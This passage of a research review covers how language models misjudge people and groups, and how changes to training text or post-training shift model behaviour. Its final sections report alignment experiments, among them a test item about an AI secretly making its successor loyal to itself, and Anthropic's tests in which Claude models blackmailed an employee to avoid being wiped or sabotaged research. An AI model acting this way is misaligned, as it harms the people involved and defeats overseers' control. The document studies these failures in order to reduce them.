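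Post-trained models can predict choices between gambles better than base models and still be wrong about people. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 such choices. The rational choice is the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so it is the rational choice over a certain $5, but many people would take the $5.

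When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions correlated with the rational choice at 0.94. People's real choices correlated with the rational choice at only 0.48, and with GPT-4o's predictions at 0.61. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o described less rational behaviour, which was closer to what the humans had done.

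People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second experiment, models had to infer what somebody liked from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's, and both assumed that the person had chosen rationally. A model can therefore agree closely with people's judgements about others and still predict badly how those others will behave. This is another reason not to treat people's suspicions about Dr Bauer as the truth.

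A model can overestimate people's rationality without overestimating their kindness. In the trust game, a rational player might keep all the money, or might return a fair share to protect a reputation. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing could partly explain the overestimate of rationality, because editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from books and articles before models are trained on them. If so, this skew in the training text makes people look better than they are.

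### Why web text may still skew expectations

These results don't fit well with the view that hostile web text makes models cynical. Finished assistants are often too charitable, at least about whistleblowers. Base models, which have learned from web text without later correction, predict bargaining and retaliation better than assistants do. But neither finding shows that web text portrays people accurately.

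An assistant could judge people charitably because of its post-training, its training text or how it uses a rating scale, and Wu and Dreher say their data can't separate these causes. The training text contains plenty of flattery, from company websites to admiring profiles of whistleblowers. Charity could therefore come from skewed text too, though people worry less about skew in that direction.

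The result for base models has a different limitation. A correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with people's choices, not whether they are right on average. Suppose people accept three kinds of offer 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. A model that predicted 15%, 30% and 45% would get the same correlation as one that predicted the correct figures, although it would greatly overestimate how often people reject offers. Shapira and colleagues could check for this in their existing data by comparing the average predicted acceptance rate with the real one.

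The repeated games also test how well a model predicts people's responses to an insulting offer or a broken promise that is already in the prompt. Models might learn this quite well from skewed text, because web text probably overstates how often people insult or cheat each other but may be accurate about how they respond. A model trained on a corpus full of arguments could therefore predict these responses very well and still greatly overestimate how often people argue.

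### Hostile readings of ambiguous acts

Psychologists use the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire to measure how readily people see hostility in ambiguous behavior, such as a colleague walking past without saying hello. It describes unpleasant events with unclear causes and asks why they happened. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) used language models to score people's answers, not to answer the questions. No direct comparison of base models and assistants on such a questionnaire seems to have appeared by December 2026.

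The closest evidence comes from assistants. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 questions about ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold or a friend who hasn't repaid a debt. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each question in March 2025. Only 9 of the 72 answers left the interpretation open. The others settled on one interpretation or gave advice that assumed one, often hedging with words like "maybe".

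The model developed the user's own interpretation into a fuller story in 36% of answers to first-person questions, compared with 19% of answers to questions about somebody else. In other answers, it replaced the user's worry with a more comforting account. For example, when a student feared that a teacher had a low opinion of them, Claude said they were "probably reading too much into it".

Yuan and colleagues did not count how many interpretations were hostile, and one person coded all the answers. Still, their results suggest that tests for hostile readings can mislead. If the person in the story already sounds suspicious, a suspicious answer may only show that the model agrees with its user.

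*Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026), which is about how models interpret ambiguous behaviour, has strict rules for its test stories. Someone must do something to a first-person narrator, who must describe it without guessing at the reason or asking for reassurance. The story can't rely only on an elaborate backstory to make a friendly act, such as an apology or invitation, look suspicious.

A test for skew would also need to compare the answers with recorded conduct, such as the videos of small favours that Rossi and colleagues analysed. Researchers could describe only the start of such scenes to a base model and its post-trained version, then compare the rate of help each predicts with the real rate of 79%.

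The lost-wallet study would let us compare a model's predictions with both the public's predictions and the actual results. People wrongly expected employees to report fewer wallets as the sum inside rose. A model that made the same mistake would have adopted a common human belief, while one that expected hardly any wallets to come back would be more cynical than the public and than the results justify. Since both studies are published, a model might remember the results, so the best test material would be recordings that nobody has written about.

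For the base model, the researchers should also vary the kind of document. The same scene could open a diary entry, a police report or a post on a forum for complaints about neighbours. More hostility in the forum version might only mean that the model has learned what people post there. Real diaries mostly describe ordinary days, so if the model also predicted far too much hostility in the diary version, the skew would have spread beyond the kinds of document where it began.

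## Checking whether a model turns groups into caricatures

A model that is right about people in general can still exaggerate the differences between groups. It might correctly predict how many Americans trust banks, but wrongly predict that nearly all conservatives trust them and nearly all liberals distrust them. Errors like this matter most to companies and researchers who use models as simulated survey respondents. They give a model a short profile of a person, such as a retired Republican teacher from Ohio, and have it answer questions as that person.

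*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) traces this idea to a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, which reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys. Other researchers soon raised doubts. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) examined caricature in simulations, and Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated answers varied too little and depended on the wording and timing of the prompt. Studies from 2026 find similar faults in newer models.

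### Measuring a caricature

Both kinds of caricature, making a group's members too alike and putting groups too far apart, increase the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. Statisticians call this share η² (eta squared):

η² = variation between groups / total variation

The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between each answer and the overall average. To get the variation between groups, we replace each answer with the average for that person's group and calculate the same sum. If η² is higher in a model's answers than in real people's, the model has exaggerated the importance of the group.

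In this invented example, two groups of four people rate a policy from 1 to 10.

| | Group A | Group B | Variation between groups | Total variation | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 8 | 28 | 29% |
| Model 1: members too alike | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| Model 2: groups too far apart | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 8, 9 | 32 | 52 | 62% |

Model 1 has the right average for each group (4 and 6) but too little spread within the groups. Model 2 has the right spread, but its averages are 3 and 7. Their values of η² are similar, so a study should also report the gap between the group averages and the spread within each group.

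A high η² can also mislead. Suppose someone knows the real ratings but has to guess each person's rating from their group alone. The guesses with the smallest squared error are 4 for everyone in group A and 6 for everyone in group B. Group membership then explains 100% of the variation in the guesses, although the guesser has no false beliefs about either group. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the model how likely each answer is.

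### How strongly profiles determine the answers

Chen and colleagues tested two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) and two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries. For about 100 real respondents per question, they gave each model facts such as the person's age, sex and education and, for Americans, political views and party. They asked for the person's answer in one prompt and for the probability of each possible answer in another.

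Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' opinions on whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the variation among people and up to 67% in the models. The share of real people with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

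These are extreme cases. When the models gave single answers, the median excess in η² was 3 to 8 percentage points on the American survey and 3 to 14 points on the World Values Survey. The American figures rest on only three questions, because η² requires answers that form a scale.

Part of the median excess may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues calculated η² for people from the full surveys, but for models from about 100 simulated respondents per question. In small samples, groups differ somewhat by luck. If k groups have no real differences and n people answer, the expected value of η² is

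(k − 1) / (n − 1)

For seven political categories and 100 respondents, that is about 6%. Chance can't explain a figure of 67%, but without a correction it could account for much of an excess of 3 to 8 points. Chance affects comparisons between countries even more, since 100 respondents spread across 63 countries would leave only one or two for each.

The excess remained when the models gave probabilities instead of a single best guess, so asking for a best guess doesn't fully explain it. Sonnet's median excess was about 10 points on both surveys when it gave probabilities. Larger models did no better. With single answers, the larger Llama had a median excess of 14 points on the World Values Survey, compared with 3 for the smaller one, and Sonnet's excess was higher than Haiku's on both surveys.

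An organisation that relied on such answers could easily target the wrong people. Sonnet typically exaggerated the gap between the highest and lowest groups by a factor of 2.3 on the American survey and 2.5 on the other. It also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% and 72% of cases, respectively. On one question about whether governments or individuals should be responsible for people's needs, real answers differed by less than 5 percentage points between education levels, while the simulated answers differed by 74.

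Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to prompts that give only demographic facts. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, used profiles that also described personal values. They based each profile on one of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions as that person. The profile explained 19% of the variation in people's real answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Chance can't have inflated these figures much, because Suchecki and Florès tested their statistical predictions on respondents whose data they hadn't used to make them.

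They also expressed the variation explained by the profile as a fraction of the total variation in real answers. This was 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.19 for people, so the models exaggerated the differences between people with different profiles. We can combine these figures with the earlier ones to estimate how much people with the same profile differed. For Gemini, the total variation was 0.62 / 0.70, or 0.89, which leaves 0.27 that the profile doesn't explain. The same calculation leaves 0.17 for GPT-5-mini, and the figure for real people is 0.81. The models therefore also made people with the same profile too alike, with about a third of the real variation for Gemini and a fifth for GPT-5-mini.

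Asking the same question again did little to restore the missing variety. Repeated answers for one profile varied only 12% as much as the answers of real people who share a profile. A simulated respondent's answers are therefore weak evidence about the individual behind the profile. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer for a profile, but at only 0.28 with the answer of the person it was simulating.

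In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found both errors in how models portray American parties. The table shows their results for a survey on five issues, including climate policy, taxes and veterans' care. Each number is the model's figure divided by the figure for real people.

| Model | Share of variation explained by party | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Correlation between unrelated opinions |
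|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 7.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 4.7 |

The last column shows that the simulated people were too consistent across issues. Real people's views on climate policy only weakly predict their views on veterans' care. GPT-6.1-Sol had the most extreme results, but it answered all of a person's questions at once, while the other models answered them separately. Answering the questions together may have made its answers more consistent.

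### Guesses about political parties

A model can also caricature a group when describing it directly. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked six older models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on scales from a long-running American election survey. On the health insurance scale, 1 meant a government plan and 7 meant private insurance. Republicans placed themselves at 4.9 on average, and Democrats at 3.1. People who guessed the parties' positions put Republicans at 5.1 and Democrats at 2.9, while GPT-3.5 put them at 6.9 and 2.3.

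To summarise the exaggeration, Jeoung and colleagues used this equation:

guess for Republicans = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

γ is 0 for an accurate guess and 1 for a guess that puts Republicans twice as far from the real Democratic average as they really are. Averaged over ten topics, γ was 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models. Most of the human exaggeration came from a question on women's rights, where the real gap was only 0.27 points, so a modest error produced a very large γ.

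The comparison between models and people isn't entirely fair. The survey began in 1948 and its averages combine answers from many years, whereas a model may describe the parties as they are now. The researchers also compared guesses about a party with the views of its supporters, and a party's official position can be more extreme than its average voter's. But the people who guessed answered the same question as the models, so this ambiguity doesn't explain why the models exaggerated more than people did.

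### What reduced the exaggeration

Jeoung and colleagues tried warning the models about stereotypes, asking them for reasons and having them revise their answers. They scored each model by how much more likely it was to give a party's most distinctive answer when answering for that party than for the other. On the election questions, GPT-4's score fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, closer to the 18 they calculated for real respondents. The scores of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B started at about 11 and didn't consistently improve. The score also falls when a model's answers become more random, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model portrays the parties more accurately.

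Such remedies often make answers more random. Bang and colleagues tried raising the temperature (which makes a model choose less likely answers more often), telling the model that real people hold mixed views, and giving each simulated person a life story. With Qwen, these changes made unrelated opinions less correlated, but they also made simulated people much less consistent. Real respondents who answered the same questions again ten days later switched sides in 8.1% of cases, while simulated people who answered twice switched in 14.9% to 18.1%. A company could easily mistake these switches for a real change of opinion.

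Bang and colleagues propose instead to give simulated people lasting differences. They randomly assign each one a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and some issues on which the person is more liberal or conservative than others in their party. Those with little interest depart from the party line more often. The researchers then make each person's answers more consistent and adjust the totals to match published survey results for each party.

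With this method, the correlation between unrelated opinions in Qwen's answers fell from 1.7 times the human level to 1.1 times, and simulated people switched sides in 7.4% of cases. The final adjustment corrects the gap between parties by design, so the drop in correlation is better evidence that the method works. The method worked less well for GPT-6.1-Sol. The added variety comes from random assignment rather than from anything the model learned about real people.

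Longer life stories have helped in some tests. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had base models write about 40,000 fictional interviews and used them as profiles. They measured hostility between Democrats and Republicans as the gap between how favourably people rate their own party and how favourably the other side rates it. Among real people, the gap was about 1.6 points. Five base models reproduced at most 42% of it when given only demographic facts, and between 43% and 82% when given the interviews.

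So those base models made the two sides too similar, and the interviews moved them further apart. When the question was what partisans think the other side thinks of them, some demographic prompts made the gap far too large. For Republicans simulated by Qwen2-72B from a list of demographic questions and answers, the gap was 4.4 points, compared with 1.2 in reality. The interviews reduced it to 2.7. Longer and more consistent interviews brought one of the models closer to real answers. Kang and colleagues compared overall distributions and gaps, and this comparison would not reveal the inconsistency that Bang and colleagues found.

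The interview study also shows that a model can get the gap between parties roughly right and still exaggerate how large it is relative to the spread of answers. GPT-4o, using a more elaborate method with expert summaries of each profile, gave a hostility gap of 1.26 points among Democrats, compared with 1.63 for real people. But the model's gap was 3.6 times the standard deviation of its answers, compared with 2.2 times for real people. This implies a standard deviation of 0.35 for the model and 0.74 for real people, so the model's answers had less than half the real spread.

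For someone who needs only a group's overall opinion, the simplest remedy is to ask the model for it directly. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared this with simulating individuals on 59 economic questions. It measured error as the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the real one. Direct estimates from the post-trained Qwen3-14B had an error of 21%, compared with 46% for its simulated individuals. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on direct estimates, had an error of 14%. Direct questions don't remove all exaggeration, as the excess in Sonnet's probability estimates shows.

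### Whether the prompt causes it

A prompt that lists seven facts about a person implies that those facts matter. Chen and colleagues' single-answer prompt also told the model to base its prediction only on the profile. The model might have a reasonable picture of conservatives and still give a stereotyped answer because it had nothing else to use.

Suchecki and Florès tested how much models rely on particular facts by leaving some out of the profiles. Without the three most influential facts, the variation that profiles explained fell by about half. When they left out only the most influential fact, the second became the most influential for 13 of the 15 questions. But removing a fact takes away information as well as emphasis, and real people's answers would also be harder to predict with less information about them.

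A better test would keep the information constant. Researchers could state someone's party in the first line of one prompt and midway through a long account of the person's life in another. If the exaggeration were much smaller in the second version, and the person's answers remained consistent, emphasis would be a likely cause. The results so far suggest it isn't the only cause, since telling models that people hold mixed views did not solve the problem.

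### Whether post-training causes it

Post-training tends to make a model's answers more uniform, which can exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. A model that always gives each group's most common answer will show all Democrats supporting it and all Republicans opposing it, which turns a gap of 20 percentage points into one of 100.

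If post-training causes the caricatures, a base model should caricature groups less than its post-trained version does, given the same prompt. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three such pairs, using Qwen and Olmo models. They measured how much answers differed among six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. In the base models, the differences between groups were 66% to 70% of their real size. In the post-trained versions, they were 2.0 to 2.2 times their real size. The base models were also better at ranking which groups differed most.

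However, the prompts differed. The base models continued an interview in which a participant had just said, for example, that they were a Democrat. The post-trained models were told to answer as a person with that attribute, which may have emphasized it more. The comparison therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of post-training from that of the prompt.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) followed Llama 3.1 70B through several stages of training, using six World Values Survey questions in 12 countries. Within each country, the standard deviation of the base model's answers was 1.22 times that of real people's answers. The ratio fell to 0.59 after the first stage of post-training, which trains the model on example answers, and later stages barely changed it. The share of correct predictions rose by less than one percentage point. The base model again had a different prompt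 format, and random error could partly explain why its ratio was above 1.

Ziaei measured variety within countries but not how much of the variation country explains, so the result supports only half of the explanation. Less variety doesn't always exaggerate differences between groups, and can even erase them. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, GPT-4o gave the same answer for every respondent in a country. Kenyans' real answers varied widely and averaged 3.4 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10.

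Lost variety also doesn't easily explain the result for confidence in banks. The groups differ so little there that they probably share the same most common answer. A model that always gave that answer would then show no political difference, but the models showed a huge one. They must also have been wrong about how the groups differ.

Jeoung and colleagues ran a small comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B. The two gave the same answer in 40% of cases. The base model placed Republicans less far to the right than the chat version did in 25% of cases, and Democrats less far to the left in 5%. This is consistent with the newer studies, as are the small gaps between groups that Kang and colleagues found in base models with demographic prompts. But a base model that responds only partly to a profile would also make groups look too similar, so small gaps don't prove that it represents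 the groups more accurately.

### Whether models have learned people's own exaggerations

People caricature their opponents too, just as they overestimate how many Reddit users post toxic comments. Kang and colleagues cite research in which Americans overestimated how much the other party disliked them and how willing it was to undermine democracy. A model that learned people's opinions accurately would also learn these mistakes, even from text that nobody wrote for attention.

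If models erred only by copying what people believe about a group, their guesses about it should match outsiders' guesses. Kang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson that found some evidence of this. Given only a demographic label, models tended to answer the way outsiders talk about the group rather than the way its members see themselves. But the models that Jeoung and colleagues tested exaggerated party positions more than people did, so copying would explain only part of the error.

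Researchers could test this more precisely by asking Democrats, Republicans and a model to guess the views of both parties in the same month. They could also have the model guess as a Democrat and as a Republican. If it has learned people's misperceptions, its errors about each party should differ between the two roles in the same way that Democrats' and Republicans' errors differ.

### Whether attention-seeking text causes it

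Rathje and colleagues found that posts about political opponents tend to get more shares. If people write about conservatives mainly when one does something outrageous, models could learn an exaggerated picture of conservatives. A shortage of text by a group's own members could have a similar effect. African American Language, for example, is scarce in web corpora.

None of these studies traced the exaggeration to text that people wrote or selected for engagement. Base models learn directly from web text, yet they tended to understate differences between groups, which counts against a simple version of that explanation. Ziaei's results suggest that a shortage of text isn't enough on its own to produce caricatures. The base model showed as much variety within non-Western countries as within Western ones, but after the first stage of post-training, variety was 0.81 of the real level in Western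 countries and 0.43 in the others.

Web text could still contribute if post-training teaches a model to give a group's typical answer and the model learned what is typical from the web. The exaggeration should then be greatest for groups and topics that people fight about online. Political views and gender roles fit that prediction, but the 74-point difference between education levels on government responsibility fits less well.

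Researchers could also test this by pretraining one model on popular posts and another on ignored posts about the same groups and topics. They would give both models the same post-training and prompts, then compare η² in their answers. A higher η² in the model trained on popular posts would support the web-text explanation, especially if the increase were largest for the groups those posts attack. If both models exaggerated equally, popularity would be an unlikely cause, though all kinds of web text could still contain the same caricatures. A third model, trained on what members of each group write about their own lives, would help test that.

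## Changing the training text or the later training

A developer who thinks a corpus will skew a model's picture of people can remove text, add text, label text so the model learns to tell one kind from another, or leave the corpus alone and rely on post-training. Researchers have mostly judged these remedies by how rude or harmful the model's output is, and have hardly tested whether any of them makes the model's expectations of people more accurate.

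### An experiment on depictions of AI

The cleanest comparison of adding and removing text concerns depictions of AI systems, not of people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on accounts of treacherous machines makes a model more likely to act treacherously. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI.

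Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better text in a stage called midtraining. One model's corpus was ordinary web text, including whatever people write about AI. For another, the researchers removed every document that matched a list of AI-related terms, about 9% of the total, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. Two more models received ordinary text with about 1% model-written documents added, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. The added documents for one model showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, while those for the other showed them behaving well, often after considering the bad option.

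In each of the test's 4,174 questions, the model read that it was an AI, read about a situation and chose between two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect extends to situations the documents didn't cover.

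The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action. The last two columns show the results on questions with matching documents after identical post-training. For the rows marked "at the end", the researchers added the examples in a final billion tokens of training.

| Text about AI | Base model, matching questions | Base model, new questions | Post-trained, no extra instruction | Post-trained, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
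|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad examples at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 43% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Good examples at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing AI-related text. Tice and colleagues suggest that removing that text left the model with hardly any examples of an AI facing a serious choice, so it had little basis for responding when the test presented one.

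In this experiment, differences like these persisted after post-training, although some researchers expect post-training to be strong enough to override the effects of pretraining. Among the base models, the odds of choosing the bad action were about 8 times as high with ordinary text as with good examples (0.447/0.553 against 0.092/0.908). After post-training, with the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, they were still about 5 times as high. But the safety examples in the post-training dealt mainly with misuse and toxicity, not with an AI's loyalty to its developers, and the researchers left out reinforcement learning. Post-training aimed at the tested behaviour might have reduced the difference further.

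Bad examples spread throughout training made the base model slightly worse but the finished assistant better than the one trained on ordinary text (21% against 34%). This resembles what Li and colleagues found with 4chan posts. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only at the end, the assistant was worse, at 43%. They have no clear explanation for this, so a developer can't assume that bad examples will lead to a better assistant after post-training.

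A model that answered at random would score 50%, which makes the 45% for ordinary text less alarming. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because every question appeared in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest preference for one position, so some of the difference between 45% and 31% may have nothing to do with beliefs about AI. Guessing can't produce 9% or 74%, so the results for added examples are more reliable. However, the researchers trained only one model per condition, at about $35,000 each.

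The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% with ordinary text to between 45% and 47% with good examples. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say how much of this drop was due to chance.

### Whether this would work for depictions of people

Training text about how people act might change what a model expects of them. *Story Imprinting* found that an assistant could pick up traits from stories about human characters, so depictions of AI aren't the only ones that can affect a model. And if documents about how AI systems act can change what a model expects of an AI, similar documents about landlords might change what it expects of a landlord.

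But Tice and colleagues told the model that it was an AI and measured what it would do in that role, whereas a question about a landlord requires the model to predict someone else's behavior. The effect was also fairly narrow. In the base models, good examples lowered scores for psychopathy and Machiavellianism but hardly changed the five broader traits, such as agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the personality differences.

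The web also contains much more text about people than about AI. The filter removed about 46.5 billion tokens of AI-related documents, so 5 billion tokens of good examples were about one token for every nine already there. If half of the corpus described people (an invented figure), 5 billion tokens would be only one for every 50. Matching the ratio for AI text would take about 27 billion tokens.

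The most important difference is the goal. Developers want an AI to choose the bad action 0% of the time, so they can hardly have too many examples of AIs behaving well. A model's estimate of how often people behave badly should match the real rate. Adding extra examples of kind landlords to a corpus would skew it in a new way, and assistants already judge at least some people too charitably.

Getting the proportions right by adding text alone would be expensive. To lower the hostile share of text from s to t, a developer has to add

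s / t − 1

times as much ordinary text as there is already. In the earlier example, 1% of conduct was hostile but 9% of the text about it was, so the developer would need more than eight times as much text again. Tice and colleagues got a large effect from far less, probably because their documents described the tested situations directly and explained what an AI does in them. A developer could try something similar for people with documents based on real records. If landlords ignored 12 of 100 repair requests, the documents would show 12 ignored requests and 88 others. No test of this idea seems to have appeared by December 2026.

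Tice and colleagues also tried to teach decent conduct through novels, with little success. They rewrote out-of-copyright books to include an admirable AI. Huckleberry Finn, for instance, gained a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents written for the test situations. Much of a novel is plot and scenery, and a model of this size may not have been able to apply a fictional companion's conduct to a question about its own shutdown.

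### What removing text costs

Filtering is the older remedy, and its side effects are better documented. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested it on models with 1.5 billion parameters, which are small and outdated now. They removed documents from C4 that Google's Perspective classifier scored above a cut-off, pretrained a model on the rest, and fine-tuned it for various tasks. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

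| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, but the model became worse at recognising toxicity and at answering unrelated questions. Longpre and colleagues point out that the loss in question answering may come from having less text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% of the corpus improved the score.

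Recognition fell by 5.2% on average, but the loss varied widely between tests. The strictest filter lowered scores by 1% to 2% on two tests and by 8% and 10% on two rounds of DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples, so the model evidently lost the most where hostility was hardest to spot.

Longpre and colleagues also found that quality filters increased toxic output by 7% to 11%. This may be partly because good writing contains plenty of strong language. In the Pile, another open corpus, books scored high for quality and also had the most profanity. Removing the books lowered toxic output by 6%, while removing the corpus's social sources, which made up only 1.2% of the text, made almost no difference. A developer who removes sources based on their reputation could easily choose one that has little effect on toxic output.

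The choice of tool matters as much as the cut-off. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the same sentences from a web crawl through three toxicity classifiers that developers have used. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, a program called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a classifier used for the Dolma corpus flagged 2,649. Profanity-check matched only 35.8% of the Dolma classifier's choices. They also tried a word list meant to catch hate speech. One of its five most frequent matches was "married to", so a filter built on that list would discard some text about ordinary life.

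A more precise method is to remove single tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested it on medical text. It removed as much medical ability as discarding whole documents and did less damage to other abilities. It also worked better on larger models, and the largest was only about as good on medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. A developer could use the method on forum text to cut an insult and keep the patient reply below it. But Rathi and Radford were trying to remove knowledge of a subject, and few developers want to remove all of a model's knowledge of hostility.

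Toxicity filters don't remove polite advice on recovering a deposit, so a model trained on filtered text can become more courteous and still predict that most landlords keep deposits.

### Labelling text instead of removing it

A developer can also keep hostile text and label it. Each document in the corpus begins with a label such as "hostile" or "civil", and the model learns which kind of text follows each label. To get polite output, the developer starts the prompt with "civil". *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) cites an experiment by Korbak and colleagues, who trained models with scores based on human preferences. The models wrote less toxic text even when the prompt contained no score. Web addresses can also serve as labels, as Gao and colleagues showed with the address of the English Wikipedia.

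Labels let developers keep all of the training text. A moderation program could still use what the model had learned from hostile posts, while a chatbot built on the same model stayed polite. But in practice a classifier has to label the whole corpus, and the model would learn the classifier's mistakes along with its correct labels.

Labels also don't produce the right rates. In the corpus described earlier, 9% of passages about some situation are hostile, although the rate in life is 1%. A model trained on it will write a hostile continuation about 9% of the time without a label and almost never with the "civil" label. Neither figure is a good prediction of what people do. Labels for the kind of source could be more useful if some of the sources are representative. A model that had learned to distinguish a letting agency's complete repair log from a complaints forum could be prompted to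 continue the log.

Failures are most likely when the label is missing or when a user supplies the wrong one, so a team should test a labelled model with no label, with the hostile label, and with prompts whose wording contradicts the label.

### Blackmail, and the limits of post-training

Post-training is cheaper than any change to the corpus because the developer doesn't have to pretrain the model again. When post-training fails, the model usually behaves well in situations like those in the post-training examples and badly in others.

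Anthropic's blackmail tests are a well-documented case. In one fictional scenario, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the AI. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, an article for the general public, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of tests.

In the longer technical report, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, either in its safety examples or in its training on other skills. They concluded that it mostly hadn't. They thought the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story, because safety training had not covered the situation. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, whereas in the blackmail tests the model acted on its own, using tools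 such as email.

Several results support this view. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it had left the character that safety training had shaped. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about admirable AI systems, none of them about blackmail, reduced bad behaviour even though the later training stayed the same, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of its usual safety training, the rate of bad behaviour fell only slightly before levelling off, which suggests that this training was too weak rather than harmful.

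The researchers then compared remedies, using the average over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in scenarios much like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with explanations based on the model's values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
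| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice to users worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and also led to better behaviour in a broader set of tests. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without the revisions, the rate of bad actions was 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

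Adding text also worked, though less completely. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories that described how a character set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation to the other documents cut bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Fiction helped more here than it did for Tice and colleagues, possibly because the stories explained the characters' reasons or because Anthropic's models were more capable.

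Anthropic reports that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards never commit blackmail in these tests. But Silicon Canals points out that, according to a footnote, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate just below 1%, and later models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test. Sonnet 4.5 also shows the risk of training directly on scenarios like the test. Despite its low blackmail rate, it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

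### Doubts about the cause

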